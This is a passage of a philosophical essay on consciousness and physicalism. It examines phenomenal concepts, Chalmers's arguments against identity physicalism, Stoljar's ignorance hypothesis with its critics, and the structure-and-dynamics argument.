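### Thinking about pain by having it

Papineau's view raises the question of why this identity is so much harder to believe than others. Many identity physicalists answer that we think about our own experiences with special "phenomenal concepts", which would make pain seem irreducible even if it were B. Carruthers and Veillet (2007), in *The Phenomenal Concept Strategy*, describe this as a reply to several arguments, including the zombie argument.

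Brian Loar proposed an influential version in 1990. A walker in the desert may learn to recognise a certain sort of cactus, and think of it as "one of those", without knowing anything else about it. A botanist may know the same species by its name and full description. The walker cannot tell from her concept alone that the botanist is talking about her cactus. Loar suggested that we recognise pain in this way, while a neuroscientist describes the same state in other terms.

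But the walker recognises the cactus by its look, which is distinct from its species. If we recognise B by how it feels, the feeling might likewise be a further property, one the dualist can claim is not physical. J.J.C. Smart discussed an objection of this kind in 1959 and credited it to the philosopher Max Black. Block, in *Phenomenal Concepts and Max Black's Objection*, considers it one of the major arguments for dualism and tries to refute it. Loar's answer was that pain involves no further property, because we recognise pain by the pain itself.

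Balog (2012), in *In Defense of the Phenomenal Concept Strategy*, explains how this could work. On Balog's account, when someone in pain thinks about how it feels, the pain is literally part of her thought. Papineau has compared such thoughts to quotation. Putting quotation marks around a word gives us a name for the word that contains the word itself. Similarly, a thought about pain might have the form "that state: ...", with the pain itself filling the blank. Most concepts don't work this way. Any pattern of neurons can serve as a thought about water if it is connected to water in the right way, but this kind of thought is about pain because it contains pain. Thoughts about yesterday's pain, or about someone else's, depend on thoughts of this basic kind.

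This would explain why zombies are conceivable. The concept picks out pain without describing what pain does or what it is made of, so someone could suppose that all the physical facts hold and nobody is in pain without contradicting her concept of pain. It would also explain why a description of B seems to leave something out. A thought about one's own pain contains pain, but a thought about B in a neuroscientist's terms does not. Papineau calls it a fallacy to conclude that the two thoughts are about different things. A thought can refer to pain without containing it, just as the word "soup" refers to something hot without being hot.

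Sundström (2008), in *Is the Mystery an Illusion?*, questions whether people commit this fallacy. The phrase "John's most salient current experience" needn't bring any colour to mind, but people have no trouble believing that John's most salient current experience is an experience of red. Papineau replies that we may imagine red without noticing when we think about John. A simpler explanation is that the phrase already describes John's state as an experience, whereas "activity in visual area V4" does not. If so, Papineau's fallacy is not the main source of the intuition, although phenomenal concepts might produce it in some other way.

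### A zombie who argues for dualism

Identity physicalists also try to show directly that the dualist's reasoning must go wrong somewhere. Balog (1999), in *Conceivability, Possibility, and the Mind-Body Problem*, starts from an argument that she finds in the work of Jackson, before he changed his mind, and Chalmers:

1. If physicalism is true, every truth follows a priori from the physical truths.
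2. People are sometimes in pain.
3. It does not follow a priori from the physical truths that anyone is in pain.
4. So physicalism is false.

If this argument is sound, there could have been a world with all our physical facts and nothing else. In that world, a zombie Jackson presents the same argument word for word. But physicalism is true there, so his conclusion is false. The argument is valid, so at least one of his premises is false too.

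Balog then argues that if Jackson's premises are true, so are the zombie's. Line 1 is a general principle that holds in every possible world if it holds in any. In line 2, the zombie can't mean what we mean by "pain", because he has never felt any. Balog thinks he means the brain state that makes him groan and reach for an aspirin, and zombies are sometimes in that state. In line 3, the zombie applies his word "pain" to himself as directly as we apply ours, so he is no better able than Jackson to deduce from physics when it applies. All three of the zombie's premises would then be true, although his conclusion is false. That is impossible, so Balog concludes that the original argument is flawed, and she blames line 1.

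A dualist might reply that zombies cannot mean anything by what they say, because thought requires consciousness. Balog answers that the argument works equally well with a person who has every experience except pain. Chalmers instead denies that zombies' claims about their experiences are true. He imagines one zombie insisting that they are conscious in some sense beyond what their brains do and another denying it, and the second seems to be right.

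To avoid such disputes, Balog also describes people she calls yogis. They are conscious, but they can detect one of their own brain states directly, without any accompanying feeling. They call it "flurg" and don't know it is a brain state. She argues that nobody could deduce from the physical truths that a flurg is occurring, although flurgs are entirely physical. If she is right, line 1 is false.

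Chalmers (2006), in *Phenomenal Concepts and the Explanatory Gap*, replies that a yogi would use "flurg" to mean whatever brain state normally triggers her judgements about flurgs. If he is right, anyone who knew all the physical facts could find out which state that is and so deduce when flurgs occur, leaving nothing more to ask about them. But a person who learns which brain state triggers her judgements about pain can still wonder what pain is.

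Balog doubts that yogis would become dualists, because a yogi seems to have no insight into the nature of a flurg. The yogis therefore give little support to her case against line 1. To refute that line, she needs a concept that picks out a brain state without even the minimal description "whatever triggers these judgements". Phenomenal concepts may be like that, but she was trying to show that they are.

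### An identity or a law?

Chalmers thinks that identity physicalists misunderstand why other identities seem unmysterious. It may be senseless to ask why Clemens was Twain, but a complete record of one man's life would show that he grew up as Samuel Clemens and began to sign himself "Mark Twain" in 1863. Anyone who read it could work out that Clemens was Twain. Chalmers and Jackson think that we could also deduce that water is H2O. But Chalmers thinks that a complete physical record of the brain would not let a reader deduce that B is pain.

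The identity of pain with B would therefore be a principle that we could not deduce from anything more basic. Chalmers argues that the only other principles like this are the fundamental laws of nature, and that these laws always connect distinct properties. He accuses identity physicalists of finding something that looks like a law and calling it an identity because they already believe in physicalism.

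Papineau replies that we cannot deduce from physics that today is Tuesday, and nobody finds this mysterious. But a reasoner who also knew where she was in time could deduce it, and Chalmers and Jackson allow her that information. Papineau's point about explanation is better. Suppose we learned from ordinary evidence that pain is B. We could then explain why injury causes pain and why pain makes people pull away, because injury causes B and B moves the muscles. These explanations would be no better if we had deduced the identity. Chalmers could accept this, since his complaint is that they would not explain why B hurts.

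Chalmers also objects that the identity would be necessary in an unusual way. Someone who conceives that water is not H2O is conceiving of a possible world, the XYZ world, but if pain is B, no possible world matches what we conceive when we imagine B without pain. Chalmers calls such an identity a strong necessity, meaning a truth that holds in every possible world, even when we consider that world as actual, but that reasoning alone could not establish. He argues in *Modality and the Mind-Body Problem* that there are no plausible examples elsewhere, that nobody has a good explanation of how there could be any, and that what is possible depends on what is conceivable in a way that rules them out.

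Papineau doubts that possibility has much to do with conceivability. On a view that Kripke made popular, nobody could have had different parents. David Papineau's father is then necessarily Owen Papineau, although nobody could find this out by reflection. Chalmers replies that we can know by reflection that *if* Owen is his father, nobody else could have been. The rest is the ordinary fact that Owen is his father. No such conditional holds for birthplaces, because our concept of a person allows that someone could have been born elsewhere.

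Identity physicalists can describe their own view in the same way. We can know by reflection that if pain is B, it could not have been anything else, and the rest is the ordinary fact that pain is B. To exclude this, Chalmers has to add a requirement that we could deduce the ordinary fact from more basic ones, as he thinks we could deduce who someone's father is. Identity physicalists deny that we could deduce that pain is B. His objection to strong necessities therefore depends on his earlier objection that the identity could not be deduced.

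Papineau and Philip Goff suggest that a concept can pick out a thing without revealing anything substantial about it. If the phenomenal concept of pain were like this, our failure to see that pain is B would not be surprising. Chalmers doubts that the concept of pain is like this, and so does Goff in other work. Someone who feels pain for the first time seems to learn a good deal about what pain is. Balog doesn't want to deny this either, which is why her account treats the pain as part of the thought.

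Chalmers, like Cutter, also objects that explaining an intuition does not discredit it. Christopher Hill argued that brain states seem separable from experiences because we think about them with different faculties, but psychologists could also explain why we judge, correctly, that red squares are possible. Balog's account is a serious attempt to show why our judgements about consciousness in particular might mislead us, because it attributes to phenomenal concepts a feature that our concepts of water and squares lack.

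### Chalmers's dilemma

Chalmers concedes that a physical explanation of why we find an epistemic gap would be the next best thing to a physical explanation of consciousness. But he argues, using Jackson's character Mary, that no account of phenomenal concepts can provide one. Mary is a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour vision but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. When she leaves and sees a tomato, she seems to learn what it is like to see red.

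Let C be the claim that our phenomenal concepts have whatever special feature the physicalist uses to explain the gap. Either we can conceive of zombies for whom C is false, or we cannot.

If we can conceive of the physical facts without C, then nobody could deduce C from those facts. The gap between the brain and our phenomenal concepts would be just like the gap between the brain and pain, and the physicalist would only have moved the problem from pain to the concepts.

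Now suppose we cannot conceive of a physical duplicate of Mary whose concepts lack the special feature. Then her zombie twin's concepts have it too. When the twin leaves her room, she gains the ability to sort red things from green ones, and she can think "I am in this state now". But seeing red is not like anything for her, so she doesn't learn what Mary learns. Since the twin has the feature but not the knowledge, the feature cannot explain Mary's knowledge.

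Chalmers applies this to the quotation account by imagining an engineer who builds a system that has thoughts of the form "that state: N", where N is one of the system's own internal states. If the engineer replaced N with a different state that did the same job, there is no reason to think the system could tell. It would know that it was in *this* state, but nothing about what the state was like. The engineer could instead specify that N is an experience. This would help explain what the system knows, but the account would then take experience for granted.

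Some physicalists answer that zombie Mary does learn something just as substantial, about some other state that plays the part in her life that experience plays in ours. Chalmers allows that we might be able to conceive of such a creature, but says that when we ordinarily conceive of a zombie, we imagine someone with no inner life at all. His reply is convincing against physicalists who already agree that zombies of this ordinary kind are conceivable.

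Murillo-Lara objects that Chalmers is wrong about why zombies don't share our situation. Zombies lack a whole kind of mental state that we have, and if sharing our situation requires having all our psychological attributes, they are not a fair test of what C explains. The special feature might explain Mary's knowledge when combined with her experiences but not without them. That explanation would rely on experiences, though, and the physicalist wanted one in physical terms.

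Balog's answer in the 2012 paper is the best available. She points out that we can describe the same feature of our concepts physically, as a brain state that forms part of a representation of itself, or in terms of experience, as a thought that contains the pain it is about. The physical facts explain the feature under its physical description, and the feature under its experiential description explains what Mary learns. Balog accepts that nobody could deduce either description from the other. If physicalism is true, however, both are descriptions of one fact, and the special nature of phenomenal concepts would lead us to expect this gap as well as the original one.

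Chalmers anticipated an answer of this sort and objected that the strategy then adds nothing, because the physicalist must already believe that a gap in our knowledge need not reflect a difference in things. Balog replies that he also assumes the disputed principle that the gap does reflect such a difference. She calls the result a stalemate and thinks this is enough to keep physicalism viable. This seems right, because if her account is coherent, physicalists can explain in some detail how their view could be true despite the gap. But the account gives no reason to believe physicalism to anyone who did not already have one, and Chalmers reaches much the same conclusion about accounts of this kind.

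### What correlations can decide

Studies of which brain states accompany which experiences can refute particular proposed identities, such as the old claim that pain is the firing of C-fibres. These fibres carry signals from the skin and organs to the spinal cord. When a patient has a spinal anaesthetic, the C-fibres in an injured leg can keep firing while she feels no pain. Pain is therefore not the firing of C-fibres, though it may still be some state of the brain.

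Correlations cannot show whether pain *is* B or whether a basic law connects them, because on either view B and pain always occur together and a patient will report pain in the same circumstances. The philosopher Peter Lipton therefore suggested that scientists look for the physical causes of conscious states and leave the question of identity to philosophers.

If physiologists found neurons that fired with no sufficient physical cause whenever a person was in pain, this would be strong evidence that pain is something extra that acts on the brain. They have found no such neurons. If they never do, a dualist who accepts the evidence will probably have to say either that pain has no physical effects or that a movement such as pulling a hand away from a flame has two sufficient causes, and neither option is attractive. Balog adds that the dualist would need a great many basic laws linking very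 complicated brain states to apparently simple feelings, and that physicists know of no other laws like these.

The second point is weaker than the first. An identity physicalist who cannot deduce how B feels from physics must learn separately which brain states are pain, the taste of salt and the smell of ammonia, so she has as many basic identities as the dualist has basic laws. Her view is still simpler, because it involves fewer properties and because pain can move the hand without competing with the nerves. A dualist might find a few general laws that cover many experiences, but if those laws held in both directions, the physicalist could restate them as identities and need equally few.

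## Does incomplete knowledge of physics undermine the conceivability argument?

Identity physicalists and dualists agree that we can conceive of P without Q but disagree about what follows. People who hold the ignorance view reject the shared claim, because they think nobody yet knows enough about P to have conceived of it without Q.

The idea is old. In *The Epistemic Approach to the Problem of Consciousness*, Stoljar finds something like it in Antoine Arnauld's 1641 objections to Descartes and in John Locke's suggestion that God might have given matter the power to think. Most critics now discuss the version Stoljar set out in his 2006 book *Ignorance and Imagination*.

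### The facts we know and the facts there are

Let K be the physical truths that we know today. K is part of P, which also includes every physical truth that nobody has discovered. Most undiscovered truths have no bearing on consciousness. For example, knowing how many grains of sand lie on a particular beach would not help anyone understand pain. Stoljar supposes that we lack a whole *type* of physical truth, as chemists in 1800 lacked every truth about electrons, and that truths of this type help determine what people experience. He calls this the ignorance hypothesis.

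If he is right, defenders of the zombie argument have not established its first premise:

1. We can fill in only the physical facts we know about, so a person who imagines a zombie conceives of K without Q.
2. K without Q may be conceivable even if P without Q is not.
3. So imagining a zombie does not show that P without Q is conceivable.

Line 2 holds because adding a truth can rule out something that was coherent without it. If all you know about a whole number is that it is greater than 2, you can conceive that it is prime, and no amount of reasoning would reveal a contradiction. But if the number is also even, it can't be prime.

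A dualist could argue only that the known physical facts could hold without experience. Physicalists can accept this, because they claim that all the physical facts together fix experience. They would say that a world matching ours in every known physical respect but lacking experience must differ from ours in some unknown physical respect. Stoljar presents this as a dilemma for the dualist. If "all physical facts" includes the unknown ones, we can't conceive of what the premise describes, and if it includes only the known ones, the conclusion is too weak to refute physicalism.

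The dualist may object that she doesn't need to know what P contains, because she can think of a world with all the physical truths, whatever they turn out to be, and no experience. Stoljar told Richard Marshall, in the interview *epistemic consciousness*, that we can conceive of something in the relevant sense only if we know what it takes for it to be true. Suppose a sealed envelope contains a statement of arithmetic. You can say "the statement in the envelope is false" without contradicting yourself, but if the statement is 7 × 8 = 56, you have not conceived of a world in which 7 × 8 is something else. The dualist's best answer is that she knows what sort of truths P contains, because all physical truths are about arrangement and change.

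### The slugs

Stoljar illustrates his view with a story about intelligent slugs, an idea he took from Frank Jackson. The slugs live on a mosaic of triangular and pie-slice tiles, and in some places the slices form circles. The slugs can detect triangles and whole circles, but not slices.

The slugs first try to work out how triangles could make up a circle. Six equilateral triangles around a point make a hexagon. Using more, thinner triangles makes a shape closer to a circle, but its edges are still straight. The slugs may conclude that no arrangement of triangular tiles is a circle. They can prove this, and no discovery will overturn it.

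A slug philosopher then imagines a mosaic with the same triangles in the same places but no circles. She makes no mistake either, since a tiler could have laid the triangles and left out the slices. She may infer that the triangles don't fix the circles, just as a human philosopher may infer that K does not fix Q.

The slug would be wrong to infer that circles are a basic ingredient of her world. That inference requires knowing that triangles are the only non-circular tiles, and she knows only that she has never detected any others. A rival slug, sure that circles aren't basic, would also be wrong to insist that they must somehow be triangles, even if the two were perfectly correlated, with every circle inside a ring of triangles.

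Other slugs might have separate evidence that circles depend on something else, such as having felt a circle crack and then found nothing where it had been. They may infer that there are tiles they can't detect, but not what shape those tiles are, or that slugs will ever detect them. If they learned about the slices, they could work out that six of them around a point make a circle. A slug who then tried to imagine all the tiles in place without a circle would find a contradiction.

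Stoljar's story shows that creatures could reason well from everything they know and still have a false intuition of irreducibility. It doesn't show that we are in their position, and he offers it only to illustrate how the ignorance view could be true.

In the review *Daniel Stoljar, Ignorance and Imagination*, Trogdon (2009) argues that our position differs from that of the slugs and of people who knew no chemistry. Clever slugs could see that tiles of some other shape were the sort of thing that might make up a circle, and people who knew no chemistry could see that water might consist of something finer. But we have no idea how any truth that isn't about experience could explain experience, even in principle, and Trogdon thinks Stoljar does not account for this.

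Stoljar could appeal to Thomas Nagel's 1974 example of a philosopher before Socrates who hears that matter is energy. The philosopher would have no clue how that could be true, because he lacks the theory that gives the claim its sense. So having no clue can be a result of ignorance. But the slugs can guess what sort of thing is missing because slices and triangles are both shapes. If we can't even guess, the missing facts are probably very unlike the physical facts we know.

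Trogdon also asks why we should think that physical facts fix experience at all. Stoljar holds that they could do so even if we can't see how. Trogdon replies that we believe scientific facts fix everyday ones because science has succeeded in explaining everyday things, but it has not explained experience. This reply overlooks the evidence that anaesthetics remove pain and brain injuries change what people feel, which we knew long before anyone could explain it. But the laws a dualist posits would produce the same effects, so this evidence doesn't show that physical facts alone fix experience.

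### What might we be missing?

Patricia Churchland (1996), in *The Hornswoggle Problem*, thinks the knowledge we lack is ordinary neuroscience. A person's signature is recognisably the same when she writes it with either hand or with her mouth, and nobody knew how the brain manages this with completely different muscles. Churchland sees consciousness as one unsolved problem among many like this, and accuses people who call it uniquely hard of arguing from ignorance. If she hears a strange rapping in the woods at night, she isn't entitled to conclude that its source is otherworldly, since it may be a raccoon gnawing on the compost bin.

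She adds that people are bad at judging which problems are hard. Astronomers expected more data to explain why Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's theory predicts, but the explanation required Einstein's theory of gravity. The composition of the stars seemed a much harder problem because nobody could fetch a sample, but physicists solved it once they found that each element gives off its own pattern of colours when heated.

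Churchland thinks ordinary research can remove our ignorance, but she does not say why learning more about mechanisms would make zombies inconceivable. She doesn't think she needs to, because she regards what people can imagine as a fact about those people. That gives her a reason to reject the step from conceivability to possibility that doesn't depend on the ignorance hypothesis.

Nagel (1998) argues in *Conceiving the Impossible and the Mind-Body Problem* that we lack the concepts to see how experience and the brain are connected. Before anyone knew that sounds were waves, people could say roughly where a sound came from and how loud it was. The suggestion that a sound had microscopic parts would have had no clear meaning, and people could easily have concluded that sounds could not have parts. By contrast, we can be sure that the number 379 has no parents, whatever biologists discover,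 because the concept of a number conflicts with the concept of being someone's child. Nagel finds no such conflict between experience and the brain, only that we can't see a connection.

He also explains why we would miss a connection if there were one. To imagine a zombie, we picture a body from the outside and then suppose there is nothing on the inside, and these two acts of imagination are very different. Imagining the taste of a cigar means putting oneself in a state that resembles tasting one. If the taste depends on a certain brain state, Nagel must unknowingly put his brain into a similar state to imagine the taste. His attempt to imagine the taste without the brain state would therefore seem the same to him whether or not the taste could occur without it.

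Nagel concludes that zombies are impossible and that their conceivability is an illusion. Unlike identity physicalists, he thinks we shouldn't believe that an experience is a brain state until we can understand how it could be. That would take a new theory with a concept from which both the mental and the physical descriptions follow. More brain scans described in present terms would not give us that understanding, but scientists might one day invent the concept, as they invented that of the electromagnetic field. Nagel expects this to happen long after we are dead, if at all. He later grew more pessimistic about physicalism. In *Mind and Cosmos* (2012), he argued that the failure to reduce the mind has consequences well beyond the mind-body problem, according to Closer To Truth's *Nagel's Mind and Cosmos*.

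Colin McGinn thinks that our ignorance is permanent, because human brains can't grasp the facts that connect the brain with experience. A Martian might understand these facts but could not explain them to us. In *Strange Ignorance*, McGinn imagines people who know a great deal but, because of how their brains work, can't tell whether dogs and cats are both animals. He thinks our brains limit us in a similar way.

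Churchland also accuses McGinn of arguing from ignorance. In The New York Review of Books, he called the charge garbled and replied that we can infer some kinds of knowledge from ignorance. He is right about that. Someone who keeps failing to tell red from green in good light may conclude that her eyes can't do it. But she can compare herself with people who succeed, and we have nobody to compare ourselves with. Stoljar similarly argues that to know the answer is beyond us, we would have to know both the limits of human knowledge and that the answer lies outside them, and that we know neither.

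Stoljar does not say what the missing facts are or whether we could discover them. He suggests that instruments may fail to detect some properties of the physical world. According to Closer To Truth's *Stoljar's Epistemic View and Non-Standard Physicalism*, he thinks his defence works whether this failure is temporary or permanent. If, as Russell held, physics reveals only the world's causal structure, it could never remove our ignorance. Even ignorance that research could remove may last a long time if researchers have no reliable way to test their theories. In *Explanation, Understanding, and the Methodological Problem in Consciousness Science*, McKilliam examines the two main approaches to this problem and finds it unclear whether either can solve it.

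### Is there room for unknown facts in the brain?

David Lewis wrote that physicists understand ordinary matter under mild conditions very well, and the brain is ordinary matter under mild conditions. Physicists test their theory of the hydrogen molecule to a precision of several parts per billion. An undiscovered force is therefore unlikely to be pushing around the atoms in nerve cells. In 1925 Broad did not know the laws that govern chemical bonds, but we seem to know the laws that govern the atoms in a brain.

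Stoljar replies that Lewis's remark is true of features such as the brain's mass and shape, but that nobody understands how consciousness depends on the brain. This is true, but a dualist would also expect us not to understand it, since she thinks no physical fact would explain the dependence. So Stoljar needs a reason to think the missing facts are physical.

He can say that the missing truths need not concern fundamental physics. In another of his stories, they are principles about how lights combine to make beams of different colours. We may likewise lack principles about how the parts of a brain combine. If these principles follow from K, an ideal reasoner could work them out, and K without Q only seems conceivable, like Euler's conjecture. If they don't follow from K, a critic will ask why they count as physical principles rather than the dualist's laws connecting brains with experience.

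In *Forward*, which opens a 2023 book by Stoljar and the philosopher Amy Kind, Jackson suggests an answer to the critic. Physicists learn about the world through its effects on measuring devices, and there may be many properties that such effects don't reveal. This reason for believing in extra properties has nothing to do with consciousness, so we can reasonably call them physical in a wide sense. Jackson's argument gives Stoljar a reason to expect unknown physical properties, but not to expect that they matter to pain.

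### Papineau's two objections

In his review of Stoljar's book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Papineau asks how any discovery could leave us unable to conceive of a zombie, as Stoljar's argument requires. The missing facts would be objective, so people could understand them from many points of view, whereas we seem to understand what pain is like only by having felt something of the kind. Papineau finds it hard to see how knowing those facts could make the absence of the feeling inconceivable.

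Stoljar answers that this confuses understanding with necessity. Someone might know an objective fact without understanding the experience it guarantees, perhaps because she has never had that experience. A person who understood both might still see that the fact guarantees the experience. He gives the example "if John is a number, then John is not in pain". Someone with no concept of pain can understand only the first half, but anyone who understands both halves can see that the whole must be true.

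Papineau accepts the general point, but he notes that the example is about the absence of pain, so it does not help him understand how a physical fact could guarantee that someone *is* in pain. The complaint is fair, and nobody has produced a positive example. But if the ignorance view is true, we should not expect to have one yet. Before the slugs knew about slices, they could not have given an example of a non-circular fact that guarantees a circle.

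Papineau also sees a tension in Stoljar's position. McGinn and Russell think the missing facts are very unlike any we know, which makes it a little easier to believe that they could solve the problem. Stoljar, by contrast, compares our ignorance with ordinary gaps in past science, such as those that misled Descartes about language and Broad about chemistry. If the missing facts are that ordinary, it is hard to believe that they would make zombies inconceivable.

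Replies to the story of Mary, the scientist in the black-and-white room, raise a similar worry. Paul Churchland and David Lewis pointed out that she would still seem to learn something on seeing red even if her lessons had covered non-physical stuff such as ectoplasm. So the intuition that she learns something does not seem to depend on which facts she has studied. If it would survive the addition of any facts at all, ignorance of particular facts can't produce it, and we would have reason to think the ignorance hypothesis is false.

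Stoljar has two good replies. First, Mary lacks a concept, and the example of John and the number shows that lacking a concept is compatible with a necessary connection. Second, when we judge that further lessons wouldn't help her, we don't know what those lessons would contain. A century of neuroscience has not weakened the intuition, which is some evidence against him. But a century of chemistry had not removed Broad's doubts about compounds either, and those turned out to be mistaken.

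Papineau's other objection is that physicalists don't need to make zombies inconceivable. Stoljar says little to defend the step from conceivability to possibility, beyond noting that philosophers often rely on it. For example, Hilary Putnam argued against behaviourism, the view that to have a mind is to behave in certain ways, by describing a perfect actor who behaves like someone whose mental states differ from his own. Robert Nozick argued against the view that only pleasure matters by describing a machine that gives its users a life of pleasure but little else of value. Stoljar thinks that giving up such arguments would cripple philosophy.

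Papineau replies that these are special cases. Behaviourists usually made a claim about what mental words mean. Imagined cases can refute such claims, and moral theories too. Identity physicalists claim to have discovered something, as chemists did about water, and an imagined case doesn't refute a discovery. Stoljar suggests that calling zombies conceivable should mean only that they appear possible. Physicalists do have to explain that appearance, but Papineau points out that they can treat it as a mistake and look for its source in how we think about experience.

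I think Papineau is right that physicalists have a choice. Stoljar rejects the alternatives to the ignorance view because he thinks every attempt to find the source of the mistake, including the appeal to phenomenal concepts, has fatal flaws. That judgment is too harsh for Balog's account, because it leaves identity physicalists and dualists in a stalemate. But a physicalist who finds Balog's account unconvincing can still adopt the ignorance view.

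### Does ignorance help the physicalist?

In *The role of ignorance in the problem of consciousness*, Brie Gertler agrees that we are ignorant in the way Stoljar describes, but argues that this ignorance may threaten physicalism at least as much as dualism.

Appealing to unknown physical facts may weaken Papineau's causal argument for identifying pain with a brain state. The argument identifies pain with one of the known processes that pull a hand away from a hot stove. If pain consists partly of unknown physical facts, its contribution to the movement is no easier to see than if pain were not physical. Stoljar can reply that the unknown facts might underlie the known ones, as facts about electrons underlay the chemistry known in 1800, so the two would not compete as causes. But this defense of physicalism would rest on a guess about facts that nobody has found.

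The unknown facts might also favor dualism. The philosopher Galen Strawson agrees with Stoljar that we know much less about matter than we suppose, and concludes that some form of consciousness may be one of its basic features. In *Underestimating the World*, Stoljar replies that our ignorance is consistent with consciousness being basic, but that there is no point in combining the two ideas. He argues that we thought consciousness was basic only because nothing we knew about matter could explain it, and that this reason disappears if we don't know the relevant facts. But that doesn't give us a reason to deny that consciousness is basic, so if we were entirely ignorant of the relevant facts, we should be unsure whether it is.

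Stoljar can accept most of this. He uses the ignorance view to argue only that nobody now has a persuasive argument that consciousness and physicalism are incompatible. He regards physicalism itself as an empirical claim, and prefers it for other, more general reasons. He thinks that mental properties are clearly integrated with the rest of nature, and that this is hard to explain if they are basic.

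Gertler's *Dualism* (2020) rejects the familiar picture in which dualists reason from their armchairs while physicalists simply extend what scientists have found. The ignorance view supports Gertler, at least for physicalists like Stoljar. They hold that nobody has discovered the central facts about consciousness, so they can't be extending what science has found about them.

Our ignorance could concern the physical world, consciousness or both, as Alter, Howell and Kind note. If introspection reveals only part of what pain is, as Nagel suggests, then there is more to Q, as well as P, than we realise. A dualist can reply, as Kripke did, that anything that feels like pain is pain, so the feeling can't be just a sign of some hidden nature.

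Kind, a dualist, debates Stoljar in Kind and Stoljar (2023), *What is consciousness?*. In her first reply, *Ignorance is no defense*, she argues that his view is unsatisfactory. According to Jackson, Kind can agree that the physical sciences leave out some properties, and the main disagreement is about what such properties could do. Stoljar thinks they could account for consciousness, whereas Kind thinks we need properties tied to consciousness as such.

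Ignorance of physics may account for a physicalist's failure to explain pain, but it doesn't supply the explanation. It is more relevant to the claim that no physical explanation is possible. Anyone who makes that claim has to establish it, and a physicalist may reasonably ask how they could know it without knowing all the physical facts. Kind's view therefore needs support from a general claim about what physical properties, known and unknown, can explain.

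### When is ignorance a good excuse?

Stoljar imagines a man called Bill who announces that he has a theory of some disease, then reveals that his theory is that he hasn't a clue. The audience would feel cheated. Stoljar says he is not like Bill because he is answering a different question, which is whether the zombie argument shows that consciousness has no physical explanation. He answers that it doesn't, without claiming to say what explains consciousness.

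He gives three reasons to believe the ignorance hypothesis. We should never assume that we know everything, other people have been in the same position before, and the hypothesis would explain why consciousness puzzles us. None of them is strong alone. We probably lack many physical facts, but that doesn't make it likely that the missing ones bear on experience. The precedents are cases in which the intuition turned out to be wrong, which leaves out the times when people judged something impossible and were right. For example, mathematicians failed for two thousand years to construct a square equal in area to a given circle with only a ruler and compass, and in 1882 Ferdinand von Lindemann's work proved that it was impossible. Dualists and identity physicalists also have their own explanations of why consciousness puzzles us.

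Evidence for an unknown fact would be stronger if it came from outside the puzzle that the fact is supposed to solve. By the 1830s, astronomers knew that Uranus was not following the path that Newton's theory predicted. Urbain Le Verrier calculated where an unknown planet would have to be to pull it off course, and in 1846 Johann Galle found Neptune within a degree of that position. Le Verrier later proposed another unseen planet to explain the shift in Mercury's orbit. Astronomers never found that planet because it doesn't exist, and Einstein's theory eventually explained the shift without it.

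Observations could show that Le Verrier was right about Neptune and wrong about Vulcan because he said what was missing and where to look. Stoljar doesn't say which facts are missing or where to look for them, and there is no known anomaly in the behaviour of brain cells like the one in the orbit of Uranus that led Le Verrier to Neptune. No experiment now available could refute Stoljar's hypothesis. Even if neuroscientists explained everything that brains do and zombies still seemed conceivable, he could say that some relevant facts were still missing. His hypothesis could still be true, but because it would fit almost any result, the results we get give it little support.

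Ignorance does not excuse every failed reduction. Unknown biological facts could not give the number 379 parents, because what we already know about numbers rules that out. An astrologer could say that unknown facts connect the planets with people's fortunes, and we couldn't prove otherwise. But we have no good evidence that fortunes depend on the planets, so there is nothing for unknown facts to explain. We do have excellent evidence that pain depends on the brain, and the idea that pain is physical contains no contradiction that everyone can see, so appealing to ignorance is more reasonable here than in either of those cases. It would stop being reasonable if we could show, without knowing the missing facts, that no physical fact of any type could guarantee an experience.

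## Can we know now what any future physics could explain?

Chalmers thinks that we can show this. He argues that we already know what sort of truths every physical theory contains, however physics develops, and that no truth about experience follows from truths of that sort. Philosophers call this the structure-and-dynamics argument. Mărăşoiu (2020), in *The Structure and Dynamics Argument against Materialism Revisited*, takes a short version from Torin Alter, one of its defenders. It runs roughly as follows:

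1. All physical truths are purely about structure and how it changes.
2. From truths purely about structure and change, we can deduce only more truths of that sort.
3. Some truths about consciousness are not purely about structure and change.
4. So nobody could deduce all the truths about consciousness from the physical truths.

Mărăşoiu points out that this conclusion threatens only the ignorance view. Identity physicalists already accept it, and physicalists who define consciousness by what it does reject line 3. People who hold the ignorance view think that someone who knew all the physical truths could deduce the truths about experience.

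### What counts as structure?

The argument uses "structure" in a wider sense than the everyday one of an arrangement of parts, as electric charge illustrates. Two charged things at rest push or pull each other with a force of kq₁q₂/r², where q₁ and q₂ are their charges, r is the distance between them, and k is a constant, 8.99 × 10⁹ in standard units. Two protons one ångström apart repel each other with a force of about 2.3 × 10⁻⁸ newtons. Since a proton's mass is 1.67 × 10⁻²⁷ kg, this force would accelerate each one at about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ metres per second per second.

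All of this is about what charge and mass do. We can even leave out the words "charge" and "mass":

There are two properties, m and q, that come in amounts. Amounts of m are always positive, and amounts of q can be positive or negative. It is a law that if two things are at rest a distance r apart and nothing else affects them, the first accelerates at kq₁q₂/(m₁r²), away from the second if this number is positive and towards it if negative.

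The philosopher Frank Ramsey devised this way of rewriting a theory in the 1920s. The rewritten law uses only words for logic, mathematics, space, time and laws. A truth is structural if we can know a priori that it is equivalent to a sentence that uses only such words. Stoljar, in *Russellian Monism or Nagelian Monism?*, reports that Chalmers adopted a definition of this kind in 2010.

Some properties in physics are harder to picture, such as a quantum state, which is a point in an abstract mathematical space. But physicists still describe a quantum state by its mathematical relations to other states, its effects and the laws by which it changes, so it counts as structural too.

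The philosopher Alyssa Ney has objected that physicists don't describe mass only by its effects. They also describe it as a quantity that a single positive number can represent. Alter and Pereboom (2021), in *Russellian Monism and Structuralism About Physics*, reply that such mathematical facts are already part of structure. The rewritten law, for example, includes the fact that m is always positive.

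### Why the ignorance view might collapse

The claim that only structure follows from structure fits the derivations of gas pressure and of the bond between hydrogen atoms, which begin with masses, charges and distances and end with a force and an energy. Chalmers explains this by saying that a deduction needs a "conceptual hook", something in the higher-level concept that a lower-level description can satisfy. The concept of life has one, because being alive is largely a matter of growing, reproducing and so on, and we can deduce from a description of moving molecules that something does these things. He finds no such hook in the concept of pain.

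Some philosophers hope to get from physics to experience in two steps, by explaining how a brain represents things and then explaining experience as a kind of representing. Chalmers objects that "represent" has two senses. A thermostat represents the temperature of a room in the sense that it responds to it. We can deduce that from physics, but nothing about experience follows. A person can also represent a room as warm by consciously feeling its warmth. That involves experience, but we can no longer deduce it from physics.

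Experiences also have structure. Orange looks more like red than like green, and neuroscientists might find a matching pattern in the brain. Chalmers replies that the similarity between two colours as we experience them is not a mathematical similarity between brain states. We can conceive of the brain pattern without the colour experiences.

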